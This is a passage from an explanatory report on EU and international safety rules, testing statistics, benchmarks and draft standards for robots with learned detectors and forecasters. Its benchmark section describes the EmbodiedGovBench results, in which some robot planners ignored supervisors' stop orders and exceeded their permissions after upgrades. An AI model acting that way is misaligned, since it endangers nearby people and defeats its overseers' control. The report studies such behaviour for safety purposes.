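The forecaster is harder to classify. If the robot uses it only to pick a quieter aisle, and the detector still stops the robot whenever a person comes within the required distance, the forecaster serves efficiency. But if the robot may pass closer to a worker because the forecaster predicts she will walk the other way, the forecaster is part of the protective measure. The same network with the same error rate can therefore be classified either way, depending on how the maker uses its forecasts.

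### Who assesses it

Annex I of the Regulation lists products that need a stricter conformity assessment. Part A of the list includes safety components, and systems embedded in machinery, with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For everything in Part A, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. The maker can choose between three procedures:

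- In a type-examination, the notified body examines a design and certifies it, and the maker then checks that the robots it produces match the certified type.
- Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves the maker's quality system and goes on monitoring it.
- In unit verification, the notified body certifies an individual machine, which makes sense for a one-off installation.

The European Union's reason, given in the recitals, is that learned systems depend on data, are opaque, act with some autonomy and connect to other systems, which may make harm more likely and more severe. The older directive listed products by their use or protective role, but under the new rules the way the maker built the safety function is enough to put a product on the list.

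When the learned system is built into a robot, the notified body has to assess only that system. The maker can do its own assessment of the arm, wheels and battery, provided nothing else on the robot is on the list. If the maker buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed as a separate product, the robot does not need a second certificate just because it contains that detector.

The difficulty is that the Regulation never defines "self-evolving", and the warehouse robot's networks stopped evolving when the maker finished training them. According to the recitals, the third-party rule should not apply to software that is incapable of learning or evolving and that somebody programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets half of that description. It can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. What follows depends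 on which reading an authority adopts and on how the detector reaches the market:

| | Maker sells the detector separately | Maker builds the detector into its own robot |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network counts as self-evolving | Notified body required | Notified body required, for the detector only |
| Frozen network does not count | Maker may assess alone only if a harmonised standard covers everything relevant | Maker assesses alone |

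The lower left cell reflects Part B of Annex I, which lists devices that detect the presence of people, whether or not the devices learn. Their makers can avoid a notified body by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard whose use creates a legal presumption that the matching EU requirements are met. The lower right cell is the weak spot because, on the narrow reading, a maker could train a detector on millions of images, freeze it, build it into a robot and certify the result without any outside check.

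The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. A frozen network depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that goes on learning. The first network in the Columbia experiment was also frozen when it failed on the kind of scene missing from its training. Still, "self-evolving" is an odd description of a network that never changes, and a maker who wanted to save the cost of a notified body could plausibly argue for the narrow reading. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a cautious maker will assume that Part A covers the detector.

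The third-party rule may not be permanent either. The Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B. Possible grounds for keeping a category in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Both apply to learned safety functions now, but would weaken as standards and test methods mature.

### What goes into the file

The maker starts with a risk assessment, which must cover the intended use, any misuse that could result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and foreseeable hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The maker then prepares the technical documentation, completes the conformity assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the robot, followed by the notified body's number if one took part. The instructions for an autonomous mobile machine must describe the areas where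 it is meant to travel and work, and its danger zones.

The maker keeps the documentation for at least ten years. National authorities can demand any source code in it if they need the code to check compliance. This power is less useful for a learned function, because the European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that is unambiguous and understandable to humans. That describes the program that loads the camera images and runs the network, but hardly the network's parameters, which determine whether it recognises a crouching worker. An inspector would learn more from the training data and the test results.

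### What the robot itself must do

Several of the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III apply specifically to machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy.

The control system must not cause the robot to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". The movement space is easier to define and test, since an engineer can draw it on a map of the warehouse and an assessor can try to make the robot cross the line. The task is also easy to define for a robot that moves boxes between shelves, but the requirement rules out less as the definition gets broader. If a robot uses a vision-language-action model that accepts any household instruction, the maker might define its task as "housework", and it would then be hard to say that the robot has gone beyond its task when it puts a shoe in the fridge.

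The Regulation also requires that it be possible at all times to correct the robot to maintain its inherent safety. It does not specify whether a correction means a new software version, a changed setting or an intervention while the robot is moving. Under a related provision, the risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A robot that gradually learned from uneventful days to pass closer to people would break this rule. The Regulation therefore allows learned safety functions but gives a robot very little freedom to relax them by itself.

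Two further duties, listed under ergonomics, apply "where relevant". The maker must adapt the robot to respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The maker must also adapt the robot to communicate its planned actions comprehensibly to operators, for example "what it is going to do and why".

A planning network such as the one in π0.7 could show a robot's next step on a screen, and a robot can also signal its intention by the way it moves, as the hallway robot did. Explaining why the robot acts is harder, because a network can produce a plausible sentence about a worker near the shelf that does not match whatever in the network caused the swerve. The Regulation requires the communication to be comprehensible and does not mention accuracy, although a misleading explanation would do little to serve the requirement's purpose.

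The duty is also owed only to operators, whom Annex III defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A worker who only walks down the same aisle is not an operator, though she is an "exposed person" if she enters the danger zone. The forecaster mostly makes predictions about people like her, but the maker has no express duty to have the robot tell them what it plans. They do benefit from the duty to respond appropriately to people, and from a requirement to adapt the protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress to machines that share a space with people.

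All of these requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective, the maker has to come as close to it as possible. This exception rarely weakens the requirements much for a guard on a saw. It matters more for learned software, because nobody yet knows how to show that a neural network will recognise every person in every posture. An assessor will therefore have to decide whether the maker has come close enough.

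### After a software update

Suppose the maker retrains the detector because the robot keeps stopping for coats on hooks. The new version ignores the coats, but it now misses a crouching worker once in 200 encounters instead of once in 1,000. Whether the law treats the robot as a new product depends on the definition of a "substantial modification", which has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

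1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The change makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that require alterations to the safety control system, or to add measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The update meets the second condition, since the risk to crouching workers has risen fivefold. It may well fail the others, because a maker that sells robots with regular updates plans for them, and the remedy for a worse detector is better training, not a guard. The definition works well for fitting a larger blade to a saw but poorly for worse network parameters, so an update that makes the robot more dangerous may not count as substantial.

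Other duties narrow this gap. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the maker foresees, so a maker who planned the retraining should have considered how it might affect the detector. Robots still in production must continue to conform when their design changes, and a maker with reason to believe that robots already sold no longer conform must correct, withdraw or recall them. National authorities can also intervene if they find that a product presents a risk, even if it meets every requirement.

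The new detector arguably needs its own assessment too. Software with a safety function is a safety component if its maker places it on the market independently, even free of charge. Spare parts that replace identical components are exempt, but a retrained network is not identical to the one it replaces. However, an update that a maker sends to its own robots may not count as being placed on the market "independently", and the text does not resolve this.

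The result is clearer when someone other than the manufacturer makes the change. If a warehouse company retrains the detector on its own images and this amounts to a substantial modification, the company legally becomes the manufacturer and must carry out a new conformity assessment. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if their change might affect compliance. Private individuals who modify robots for their own use do not take on these duties.

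### When the AI Act counts the robot's AI as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, applies its main duties only to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. A robot's AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws, including the Machinery Regulation, and requires a third-party conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes emotion recognition, so a shop robot that reads customers' emotions could be high-risk even if it has no learned safety function.

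The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, automation or better performance does not qualify, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. So a robot's forecaster counts if a bad forecast could make the robot hit someone, even if the maker calls it a route optimiser.

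Even then, the product must require third-party assessment, which depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation and the undefined term "self-evolving". Depending on how that term is read, a frozen detector in the maker's own robot could fall outside Part A. If nothing else on the robot requires a notified body, the detector would then not be high-risk under this part of the AI Act either.

### What the Omnibus moved, and when the duties start

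The AI Act's first annex sorts product laws into two groups. For products covered by Section A laws, makers of high-risk AI have to meet the Act's requirements directly. For products covered by Section B laws, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the product law has to incorporate its requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, transparency, accuracy, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements cover only AI that the AI Act would classify as high-risk because of the product. AI systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emotion recognition, stay under the AI Act.

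The European Union also postponed the high-risk duties, because standards and national authorities were not ready. For a robot maker the calendar now looks like this:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2024 | Machinery Regulation's rules on appointing notified bodies |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus; machinery moves to Section B |
| 20 October 2026 | Obligation on EU states to set penalties under the Machinery Regulation |
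| 20 January 2027 | Most of the Machinery Regulation, including third-party assessment of learned safety functions and the requirements on autonomy |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for AI that is high-risk because of its use |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation; AI Act duties for high-risk AI in Section A products |

A maker who sells the warehouse robot in October 2026 is therefore still subject to the 2006 directive. That directive requires the machine to be safe, but the requirements that the robot keep to a defined task, allow correction at all times and communicate its planned actions are not yet in force, and neither is the category of self-evolving safety functions. EU states cannot block the resale of robots that lawfully reached the market before 20 January 2027, so some robots without the new assessment will be on sale after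 that date.

From January 2027 to August 2028, notified bodies might assess learned safety functions under general requirements, without the specific rules on training data or accuracy. The Commission could shorten this period by acting early.

### Standards and assessors

The maker of a conventional light curtain follows a standard, and the assessor checks that it did. Learned detectors have no equivalent standard yet. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Machinery Regulation and that the essential requirements still apply in full.

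Until such standards exist, the Omnibus presumes that high-risk AI in machinery meets the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements if it complies with harmonised standards under the AI Act. But the AI Act's standards are themselves late, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, so makers may wait some time for standards they can rely on. If the standards bodies miss their deadline, the Commission can write common specifications, which have the same legal effect.

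In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology too if they want to avoid liability. The maker of the warehouse robot can therefore take the separation formula from ISO 10218, but has to devise its own evidence that the detector will pick up the people the formula is meant to protect. Two careful makers could easily choose different test images and different acceptable miss rates.

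The notified bodies face the same difficulty. An EU state notifies each body for particular categories, which the Commission publishes, rather than for machinery in general, so a body that certifies vehicle lifts cannot certify a learned detector unless its notification covers that category too. States have been able to appoint bodies under the new rules since January 2024. Their preparations under the AI Act have been slow, and the European Union says delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks are one cause of higher compliance costs.

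Moving machinery to Section B also changes what expertise assessors must show. The Omnibus introduces codes for notified bodies under the AI Act, which specify the kinds of AI each body is competent to assess. Separate codes cover systems that process images and video and systems that learn from their environment. The product codes cover only the laws in Section A, which no longer include machinery law. A body that assesses the warehouse robot must be competent under the Machinery Regulation, but it does not need these AI codes. EU states could check for the same expertise when they appoint machinery bodies, and it would be sensible to do so.

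### Double regulation or weaker duties

Manufacturers objected to facing two laws for one machine. EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that detects people, which could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. After the Omnibus, a manufacturer should no longer have to assess the AI component under one law and the whole machine under the other. ERTICO, a mobility organisation, welcomes the package in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* as more proportionate and friendlier to innovation. The cost of paperwork matters in this industry, where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized.

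The complaint about duplication is partly overstated. For products that remain in Section A, the maker follows the procedure in the product law, and that assessment includes the AI Act's requirements. The same would have applied to machinery. The duplication came more from having to reconcile two sets of requirements, standards and authorisations than from a second full examination of the robot. The recitals of the Omnibus describe the AI Act's requirements as complementing product law without duplicating it, but a few paragraphs later they justify moving machinery because the two laws might overlap.

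Others may worry that some duties will be dropped when the rules are moved. EUROGIP says the legislators aim to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, which is a substantial safeguard. However, its mandate is to add health and safety requirements, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The new requirements should deal with a detector that often misses wheelchair users, because that is a safety problem. Machinery law is poorly suited to addressing the separate problem that arises if the detector also records how often each worker pauses.

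The list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must reflect also omits Article 26, which sets duties for businesses that use high-risk AI. A warehouse company will have to follow national workplace law instead, which the Machinery Regulation allows for. On a literal reading, even the AI Act's ban on manipulation no longer applies directly to a robot's high-risk safety system, although it would still apply to a conversational system in the same robot.

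The move to a single rulebook seems defensible, since machine makers and their assessors already know the Machinery Regulation and most of the lost duties are due to return. The delay is harder to defend on safety grounds. If the Commission's requirements are weak or late, the simplification will put the people who work beside these robots at greater risk.

### How far the rules reach a forecast

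Assessment by a notified body, the strictest part of the system, applies to the forecaster only if it performs a safety function. It does so when the robot keeps a shorter distance from a worker because the forecaster predicts that the worker will stand still. If that prediction is wrong, the robot will be too close to stop in time, so a notified body should examine the forecaster before sale. If the robot always keeps the full distance and uses the forecast only to choose an aisle, the maker can assess the forecaster without a notified body.

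A forecaster that makes the robot slow down earlier than the fixed rule requires is an intermediate case. If the maker relies on this extra caution in the risk assessment, the caution is a protective measure and the forecaster performs a safety function, but it probably does not if the maker treats the caution as a bonus. Makers therefore have an incentive to claim no safety benefit from their forecasts. This is fine where a simple fixed distance is enough by itself, because the outside assessor can concentrate on the part that enforces it. The incentive is more troubling for a robot in a crowd or a humanoid with an uncertain stopping time, because a fixed distance may be impractical and people's safety may depend on the forecast even if the maker claims no safety benefit from it.

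Annex III still applies to a robot whose forecaster has no safety function. It requires that errors in the logic of any control system not lead to hazardous situations, and that the maker prevent dangerous contact with moving parts. If the robot turns into an aisle because it expected a worker to keep walking, and hits her when she stops, the maker is bound by these requirements even though the forecaster was never a safety component. Machinery has to be safe under conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee, and a worker who stops, or turns back for a forgotten box, is easy to foresee. A robot that is safe only when she does the most likely thing does not meet that standard, even if the maker argues that the network made no error because it gave the most probable answer.

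Annex III of the Regulation does not set an acceptable rate of wrong forecasts or list the situations in which a maker must measure that rate. For separation distance, by contrast, an assessor can check the value against the formula in the second part of ISO 10218.

It covers robots that predict one another even less fully. The risk assessment must include interactions between machines that are arranged and controlled to work as a whole, such as a fleet under one traffic system. Two robots from rival makers that happen to share a corridor are not such a whole. Each maker could reasonably foresee that its robot will meet others, and would be wise to allow for it, but neither has an express duty to find out how the other's robot will respond.

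## Testing robots whose behaviour cannot be listed in advance

A notified body examining a learned detector and a maker certifying its own robot both have to decide whether the detector is good enough. The welding arm needed only a short list of tests, and an engineer who repeated them a week later could expect the same results.

A complete list of tests for a warehouse robot that predicts where people will walk would be too long to run. Encounters with a worker can differ in the worker's speed, direction, posture, clothing and load, and in the lighting, the floor, the shelves that block the robot's view, the other people nearby and the robot's own speed. With only five settings for each of these ten factors, there are nearly ten million combinations, and testing each one for a minute would take more than 18 years. A shorter list is practical, but the maker can train the robot until it passes,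 and passing is then weak evidence of how it will behave in encounters that aren't on the list. Outside testers could keep their cases secret and change them regularly, which is one argument for a national test laboratory.

The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), by the standards organisation ASTM International and the government agency Enterprise Singapore, attributes the difficulty of testing these robots to verification methods designed for deterministic, pre-programmed machines. It recommends checking robots throughout their working lives, with separate checks for each kind of place, such as hospital wards or loading docks.

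### Sampling encounters

A tester can describe how encounters vary and have a computer draw examples at random, instead of listing them all. But random draws waste effort on easy cases. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a shelf in one encounter in 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would contain about ten of these, too few to learn much from. The tester can make them half of the sample and correct for it afterwards. If the robot hits the worker in 10 of those 5,000 encounters, it fails 0.2% of the time when a worker steps out. Since that happens in only one encounter in 1,000, it adds about two collisions per million encounters in normal operation. Any error in the one-in-1,000 figure carries over to this estimate, so the figure has to come from records of real warehouses.

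Most of this testing takes place in simulation, because nobody would ask real workers to step into a robot's path 5,000 times. A simulator can get friction, uneven floors, lighting and sensor noise wrong. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore write that a robot's accuracy often falls from 95% in a controlled laboratory to 60% in the field, though they cite no study for this. They add that no globally recognised test shows whether behaviour learned in simulation will transfer safely to the real world.

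People are harder to simulate than floors. The simulator needs its own model of how people walk, and if the maker builds that model on the same assumptions as the robot's forecaster, the test will not reveal errors in those assumptions. If neither model includes the first-aid cabinet, for example, no simulated worker will walk to it, and the robot can get a perfect score without being tested on that movement. Makers can check for such gaps with recordings of real workers and low-speed trials with volunteers.

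### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its encounters, and that the encounters are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a robot has probability p of failing each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. So after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

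For a robot that passes people 1,000 times a day, the rule gives the following:

| To show a failure rate below | Encounters without a failure | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 8 years |

The first row is easy to reach and nearly worthless, since it still allows almost ten collisions a day.

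*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

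Developers can get results sooner by counting more common events, such as minor collisions or near misses. They then have to show that these events correlate with deaths, which may not be true for a machine that makes different mistakes from a human driver.

Makers of humanoids, unlike car makers, have no human accident rate to compare their robots with, and they have far less experience to draw on. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries a press release from the International Federation of Robotics, puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use at about 7,000 in 2025. The federation says most applications are still specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. Hours under remote control may reveal a weak joint, but they do not show how the software that later replaces the operator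 will behave.

### When the evidence stops applying

The rule of three assumes independent trials from the same robot in the same conditions. Real test records often break both assumptions.

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 3,000 encounters without a failure, all with the same 20 workers. If the detector's success depends mostly on what a person looks like, the test amounts to only 20 trials. The failure rate among new workers could then be as high as 14%, rather than the 0.1% that the rule gives for 3,000 trials.

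The evidence is weaker in a new kind of place, even if the robot stays the same. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 encounters, or 2%, were with crouching workers. Having no failures in those 60 shows only that the failure rate with crouching workers is below about 5%. If it were 5%, the robot would fail with a crouching worker in 0.1% of all encounters in the first warehouse, which is consistent with the overall result. In a second warehouse, where people restock low shelves and crouch in 30% of encounters, the same detector would fail in 1.5% of all encounters, 15 times as often. The Columbia observer's failure on scenes missing from its training was an extreme case of this.

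After a software update, the detector's earlier record strictly applies only to the old version. The maker can rerun the old tests, but they may include too few trials to reveal the change. In the example from European law, the update raised the rate of missed crouching workers from one in 1,000 to one in 200. The new version would still have about a 74% chance of detecting the worker in all 60 of 60 test encounters. The tester would need about 600 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

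Replaying stored camera images is a cheap way to get those 600 for a detector. It works less well for testing a change to the robot's movements, because the people in the recordings were reacting to the old movements.

Two robots of the same model can differ. In ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026), Gao Jiyang, founder of the Chinese robot maker Galaxea, says that a large learned model can amplify small mechanical differences between units, so they need systematic calibration. A test of one carefully tuned robot is therefore weaker evidence about other units from the same production line than about the robot tested.

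Tests also have to account for other machines. In 2018, robots from different manufacturers blocked one another in the hallways of Changi General Hospital in Singapore because they had no common protocol. Tests of each robot on its own could easily have missed this deadlock. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore say the incident prompted Open-RMF, open-source software that coordinates mixed fleets. Singapore now has a test site where makers can check how their robots work with lifts and buildings through this software.

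### Putting the argument in writing

No single number stays valid across all of these changes, so developers of complex systems write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The top claim for the warehouse robot might be that it will not injure people in a particular warehouse. Narrower claims support it, for example that the detector finds people in every posture common there, that the robot can stop within the distance at which it detects them, and that it slows down when its cameras degrade. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a measurement, a proof, simulation results or a record of use.

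A good safety case also lists its assumptions and how the operator will notice if they fail. If it assumes that 2% of encounters involve crouching, someone has to keep measuring that rate. It is then clear which claims an update affects: a new detector invalidates the claims about detection but not the brake tests.

The white paper recommends keeping a simple safety monitor outside the neural network, which has a practical benefit. If the monitor is a fixed program that stops the robot whenever anyone comes too close, the maker can retrain the forecaster every month without retesting the monitor. The monitor also makes it less likely that a forecasting error will cause an accident. If the forecaster and the monitor each fail once in 1,000 encounters, independently, both fail once in a million. But if they share a camera and the lights go out, both may fail at once, and the joint failure rate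 could be close to one in 1,000. A safety case therefore has to justify the assumption of independence as well as the two failure rates.

An obvious weakness of the method is that the maker writes the argument and chooses the evidence. A missing scenario can go unnoticed in a long document just as it can in a short test list, so much depends on whether the reviewer has the skill and authority to reject the document.

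### Benchmarks for judgement and control

Researchers have begun to build shared tests for hazards unrelated to stopping distance. For example, a robot that moves slowly and touches nobody can still leave bleach next to a child's cup.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark compares models' judgements of undesirable situations with people's. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated these situations from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. They also gave the models written rules of behaviour, called constitutions. The highest agreement, 84.3%, came with rules that a model had drafted and amended, rather than human-written rules or none. A successor, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), adds generated images and videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, and tests whether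 a model recognises the risk and when it would step in.

A model that scores 84.3% gives a different answer from people in about one situation in six. Nobody can convert that figure into an accident rate, because dangerous situations are deliberately much more common in the benchmark than in an ordinary kitchen. A model that answers correctly about a picture may also fail to act on that answer when it controls a robot arm.

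In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot stays within its permissions and under control when conditions change. They ran 125 scenarios in simulated homes, 25 in each of five groups. In one group, the robot lacked permission for some actions, such as picking up a knife when unsupervised. The other four introduced failing sensors, botched grasps, mid-task software upgrades, and orders from a human supervisor. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action could satisfy every rule, so a perfect score was impossible.

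The researchers compared four planners. The governance score averages four parts, for permissions, recovery, upgrades and accountability.

| Planner | Governance score | Tasks completed | Supervisor's orders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes tasks, no rule checks | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0% |
| The same planner with rule checks | 0.94 | 69.6% | 100% |
| Picks the action it rates most feasible | 0.72 | 89.6% | 0% |
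| Writes its own control code | 0.64 | 88.0% | 56% |

Three of the planners complete almost the same share of tasks, so a conventional benchmark would rate them about equally. In the upgrade scenarios, which are directly relevant to the problem of stale evidence, the planner without rule checks detected 40% of upgrades and violated the new permissions in half of the cases. With the checks, it detected every upgrade and violated no permissions, but scored only 0.32 for adapting its plan.

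The drop in completed tasks looks steep, but part of it is an artefact, because some of the supervisor's orders were to stop and a robot that obeys them does not finish its task.

The experiment is more useful for showing what to measure than for ranking the planners. Qin and colleagues wrote simplified stand-ins for two well-known planners and derived the correct answers from their own table of permissions. They also gave the winning planner a check for nearly everything they later tested. All four planners scored almost 1.0 on recovery, which Qin and colleagues attribute to scenarios that were too easy. The rule of three applies here too. The winning planner took no unauthorised action in 25 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

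### Testing the forecasts themselves

Neither benchmark tests whether a robot predicts people correctly. The usual way to test this is to show the software the first few seconds of recorded pedestrian movement and measure how far its forecast is from where each person went. In *Social GAN*, Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) gave their network 3.2 seconds of movement and had it predict up to the next 4.8 seconds. The network produced 20 possible paths for each person, and they scored only the one closest to the person's actual path, a convention many later researchers adopted.

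Scoring only the closest predicted path is a fair way to test software that offers several futures, but it makes a robot look better than it is. If ten of the paths go left at the end of an aisle and ten go right, one of them will be close whichever way the worker turns, but the robot has to move before it knows which way that will be.

The average error can be misleading too. If 98 forecasts out of 100 are off by 10 cm and two are off by 3 m, the average is about 16 cm, which is within the 20 cm margin in the earlier example of the arm, but the two bad forecasts are the ones that could lead to an injury. A tester should therefore look at the worst errors in each kind of situation, and check whether events that the software rates as 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

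Recorded pedestrians, like the walkers in the drone experiment, also never react to the robot. A forecaster can score very well on these recordings and still mispredict people in a real aisle, who slow down, step aside or stop to stare. Only trials with the moving robot can test how well the forecaster handles these reactions, but such trials are slow and expensive, and researchers have to keep them safe. Researchers also cannot tell from a high score what the robot will do with an accurate forecast, including whether it will use one to steer people.

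### Standards still in draft

For a test result to count in law, somebody has to say which tests a robot must pass and how well. Legislators usually leave this to standards bodies. At ISO, a text normally goes from working draft to committee draft, then to a wider enquiry, a final draft and publication. The main documents for new types of robot have reached these stages:

| Document | Subject | Stage |
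|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Committee draft, in consultation in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots, at home and in business | Final draft, awaiting formal approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |
| IEEE humanoid study group's report | Where humanoids need standards | Final report, 2025 |
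| China's standard system | Humanoids and embodied AI | Framework, released 28 February 2026 |
| Singapore's white paper | Gaps in standards for embodied AI | Discussion paper, June 2026 |

ISO 25785-1 covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. It fills a gap that BSI, the British standards body, describes in its notice of the project. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply in factories.

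ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard around May 2028, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She calls that fast for a standard. Europe is also preparing to adopt the standard, through a project that DIN, the German standards institute, dates from January 2026.

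ISO 25785-1 will have a limited scope even after it is published. It covers the robot itself, and a second part will cover installing robots in a workplace. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that a person drives remotely is outside its scope until the software takes over. It also excludes robots used in homes, for which ISO points to ISO 13482.

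The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. The new edition extends to service robots in personal and commercial use and includes requirements for physical contact between robots and people. *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a project page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows that the final draft entered the approval stage on 24 July 2025 and was still there almost eleven months later.

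The IEEE study group divided the work still needed on humanoids into three areas: classification, stability measurement, and interaction with people. A standard can't limit how close a robot may come to falling until engineers agree on how to measure it. The group's report recommends standards but does not set any.

China's national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI is a plan for which standards to write, not a set of finished rules. According to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026), more than 120 institutions, companies and users developed the system, which has six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry released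 a draft guideline in August, open for comment until 23 September. The draft called for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing robots and grading their capabilities, with more than 200 companies applying them.

The Chinese plan has commercial aims as well as safety ones. The committee behind it expects common interfaces and test criteria to cut costs and speed up mass production. China makes so many of the world's humanoids that its test methods could become the norm abroad before ISO finishes its work.

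Singapore's white paper grew out of a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. They identified gaps in data governance, the reliability of AI, workplace safety, communication between machines, and certification. The paper calls for collaborators, and its sponsors expect to begin with datasets. ASTM International has set up a committee on AI in manufacturing to develop test methods that address the gaps.

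### South Korea's fence

While the drafts are pending, South Korean law relies on existing safety standards to decide which industrial robots can work without a fence. ZDNet Korea reports, citing Park Ji-hoon, an adviser at the law firm Hwawoo, that Article 223 of the country's workplace safety rules in principle requires employers to fence off working industrial robots. The rule exempts robots that meet Korean or international safety standards, so a collaborative arm that satisfies the Korean version of ISO 10218 can work without a fence.

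A humanoid has no equivalent standard to meet. Park adds that a two-legged robot fits neither the legal idea of a fixed industrial robot nor that of a robot cell, so it is unclear how the rule applies to it. An employer who wants to be safe will put the humanoid behind a fence, which defeats much of the purpose of a machine designed to work where people do. If the employer leaves out the fence and someone dies in an accident, prosecutors could hold executives responsible.

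The exception is sensible in principle, because the government does not have to rewrite the rule for each new machine and a maker can sell the same design in several countries. But it leaves Korean employers waiting for a committee whose target is 2028. They may wait longer, because the need for a fence depends on the workplace, which is the subject of the second part of ISO 25785.

A government in this position could write its own interim requirements, or allow trials under close supervision and use the results as evidence. Park would rather see the international work finished quickly, because he thinks domestic rules can only follow it. His caution is understandable, because a premature Korean test might measure the wrong thing. But by his figures, industrial robots have killed about three people a year in South Korea over the past decade, and the number has been rising for three years.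 If the wait is long, some employers will put humanoids to work beside people anyway, with no agreed test to show whether that was reasonable.

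## Human supervision, stopping and override

If there is no agreed test for a humanoid that works beside people, the employer will probably ask somebody to watch it. Legislators also tend to turn to human supervision. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, starting with some of them in December 2027. How much this protects people depends largely on whether the supervisor has enough time to notice a problem and act before somebody gets hurt, which may not be the case.

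### Three ways to supervise a robot

"Human oversight" can mean that a person approves each action, that a person watches and can intervene, or that a person sets limits beforehand and reviews the records afterwards.

| Arrangement | Time the person needs | Time the robot leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Seconds to minutes per action | As long as the robot can safely wait |
| Watch and intervene | About 2 s if alert, far longer if not | The time until contact, often 1 or 2 s |
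| Set limits, review later | Hours or days | All the time before and after the work, none during it |

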